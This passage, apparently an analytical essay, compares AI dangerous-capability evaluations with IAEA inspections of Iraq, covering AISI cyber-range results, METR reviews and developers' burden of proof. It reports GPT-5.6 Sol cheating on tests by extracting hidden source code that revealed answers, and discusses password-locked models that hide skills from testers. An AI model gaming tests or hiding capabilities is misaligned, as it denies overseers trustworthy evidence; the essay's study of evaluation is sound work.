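| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* and adds that the fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so reversing the calculation for zero successes gives 95 percent confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78 percent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

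Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public would not get the same results. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

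METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, shortly before the model's release, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. If AISI had reported that summer that OpenAI's best public model could not break into a network like this, the finding would have been out of date within about three months. It would still have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but people worried about cyberattacks care about what the best available model can do.

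The test itself went out of date even faster. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models had solved it the first time and that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Since both new models succeed every time, Zero Energy in this form can show whether the next one is more capable only by how fast or cheaply it gets in. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

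A negative finding can become much weaker evidence even if the model stays the same. In September, GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, but by December AISI had seen the same model repeatedly break into a hardened network. Irregular was not wrong, because the targets and conditions were different, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from its result that Astra could not defeat strong defenses.

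Irregular's finding on evasion may have held up better than the rest of its result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had improved at attacking networks and finding flaws. Nobody was actively defending AISI's network, so AISI's results don't show how well Astra would have done against people trying to catch it.

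### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

The IAEA's best evidence in 2003 was that Iraq no longer had the equipment and experts that a revived nuclear program would need. Early claims that AI models lacked dangerous capabilities had similar support, since the models did not have the basic skills that any dangerous use would require.

Models soon acquired those skills. Transformer noted that they reached human level within a year on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023. On Lab-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024, an OpenAI model was correcting mistakes in laboratory instructions almost as well as human experts by September. Once a model has the ordinary skills, testers have to look for the dangerous capability directly, and it may show only when they elicit it. Outsiders may be able to see the data center where a company trains a powerful model, but they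 cannot tell from the building what the model will be able to do. The IAEA's argument from missing equipment therefore helps much less with today's AI models than it did with Iraq.

Openness carries over better to AI, because a cooperative developer can give testers the model itself, much as a cooperative state opens its sites. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting it up. The result was still hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. How capable the model appeared depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Iraq's leaders had a comparable problem with subordinates who disobeyed orders to cooperate, so full cooperation at the top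 does not guarantee clear evidence in either case.

AI testers' greatest advantage is that they can repeat a test many times. At the median cost, a dozen attempts on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. Testers can also estimate their detection probability, which the IAEA could not do for a whole country. A developer can train models to show a skill only when given a password, then check whether testers without the password can elicit it. If the testers succeed with 18 of 20 such models, their failure to find the skill in the next model they test is fairly strong evidence that it is absent. The evidence is not conclusive, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to find than one nobody knows about.

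AI models are improving, so last year's negative finding will also tend to make this year's models look safer than they are. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, a finding that would once have stayed valid for six months now stays valid for about three. This risk was lower in Iraq, where the nuclear industry was decaying. Unless Iraq had secretly rebuilt, the IAEA's picture from 1998 was more likely to overstate the country's abilities in 2002 than to understate them.

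This is a good reason to let doubt count against a new model, even though it should not have counted against Iraq. Anthropic did so when it cleared Sonnet 3.7, acknowledging a "very real possibility" that its next models would need stricter safeguards. A finding should state which model was tested, with what tools and with how much effort. It should lapse when the developer releases a successor or somebody finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

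Blix's warning against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed also applies to AI. A developer may be right to restrict a model when it cannot rule out a capability, but it should keep recording the result as unknown until it has better evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

Blix put the burden of proof on Iraq because Iraq had the archives and the budgets. The same argument applies to AI developers, which have the models, the training records and the test results. They also profit if a dangerous capability is ruled out, as Iraq stood to gain from the end of sanctions. However, the Security Council set Iraq's obligations, and the IAEA wrote its own reports. AI developers often set the threshold, run the tests and judge the results themselves, and they can control what outside reviewers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6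 Sol before METR could publish it.

Outside review has still been useful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used unredacted drafts to examine Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR reported in November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has sections on how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get.

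Putting the burden of proof on a developer achieves little if the developer also decides whether it has met the burden. In 2003 the Security Council could compare Washington's and Baghdad's claims with those of inspectors who answered to neither government. METR had unusually good access at Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence it relied on. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand to see the full assessment and endorses a proposal to subpoena the company. If government reviewers could read such evidence in confidence, someone with no stake in Anthropic's sales could judge whether it had proved its case without revealing its methods to competitors.
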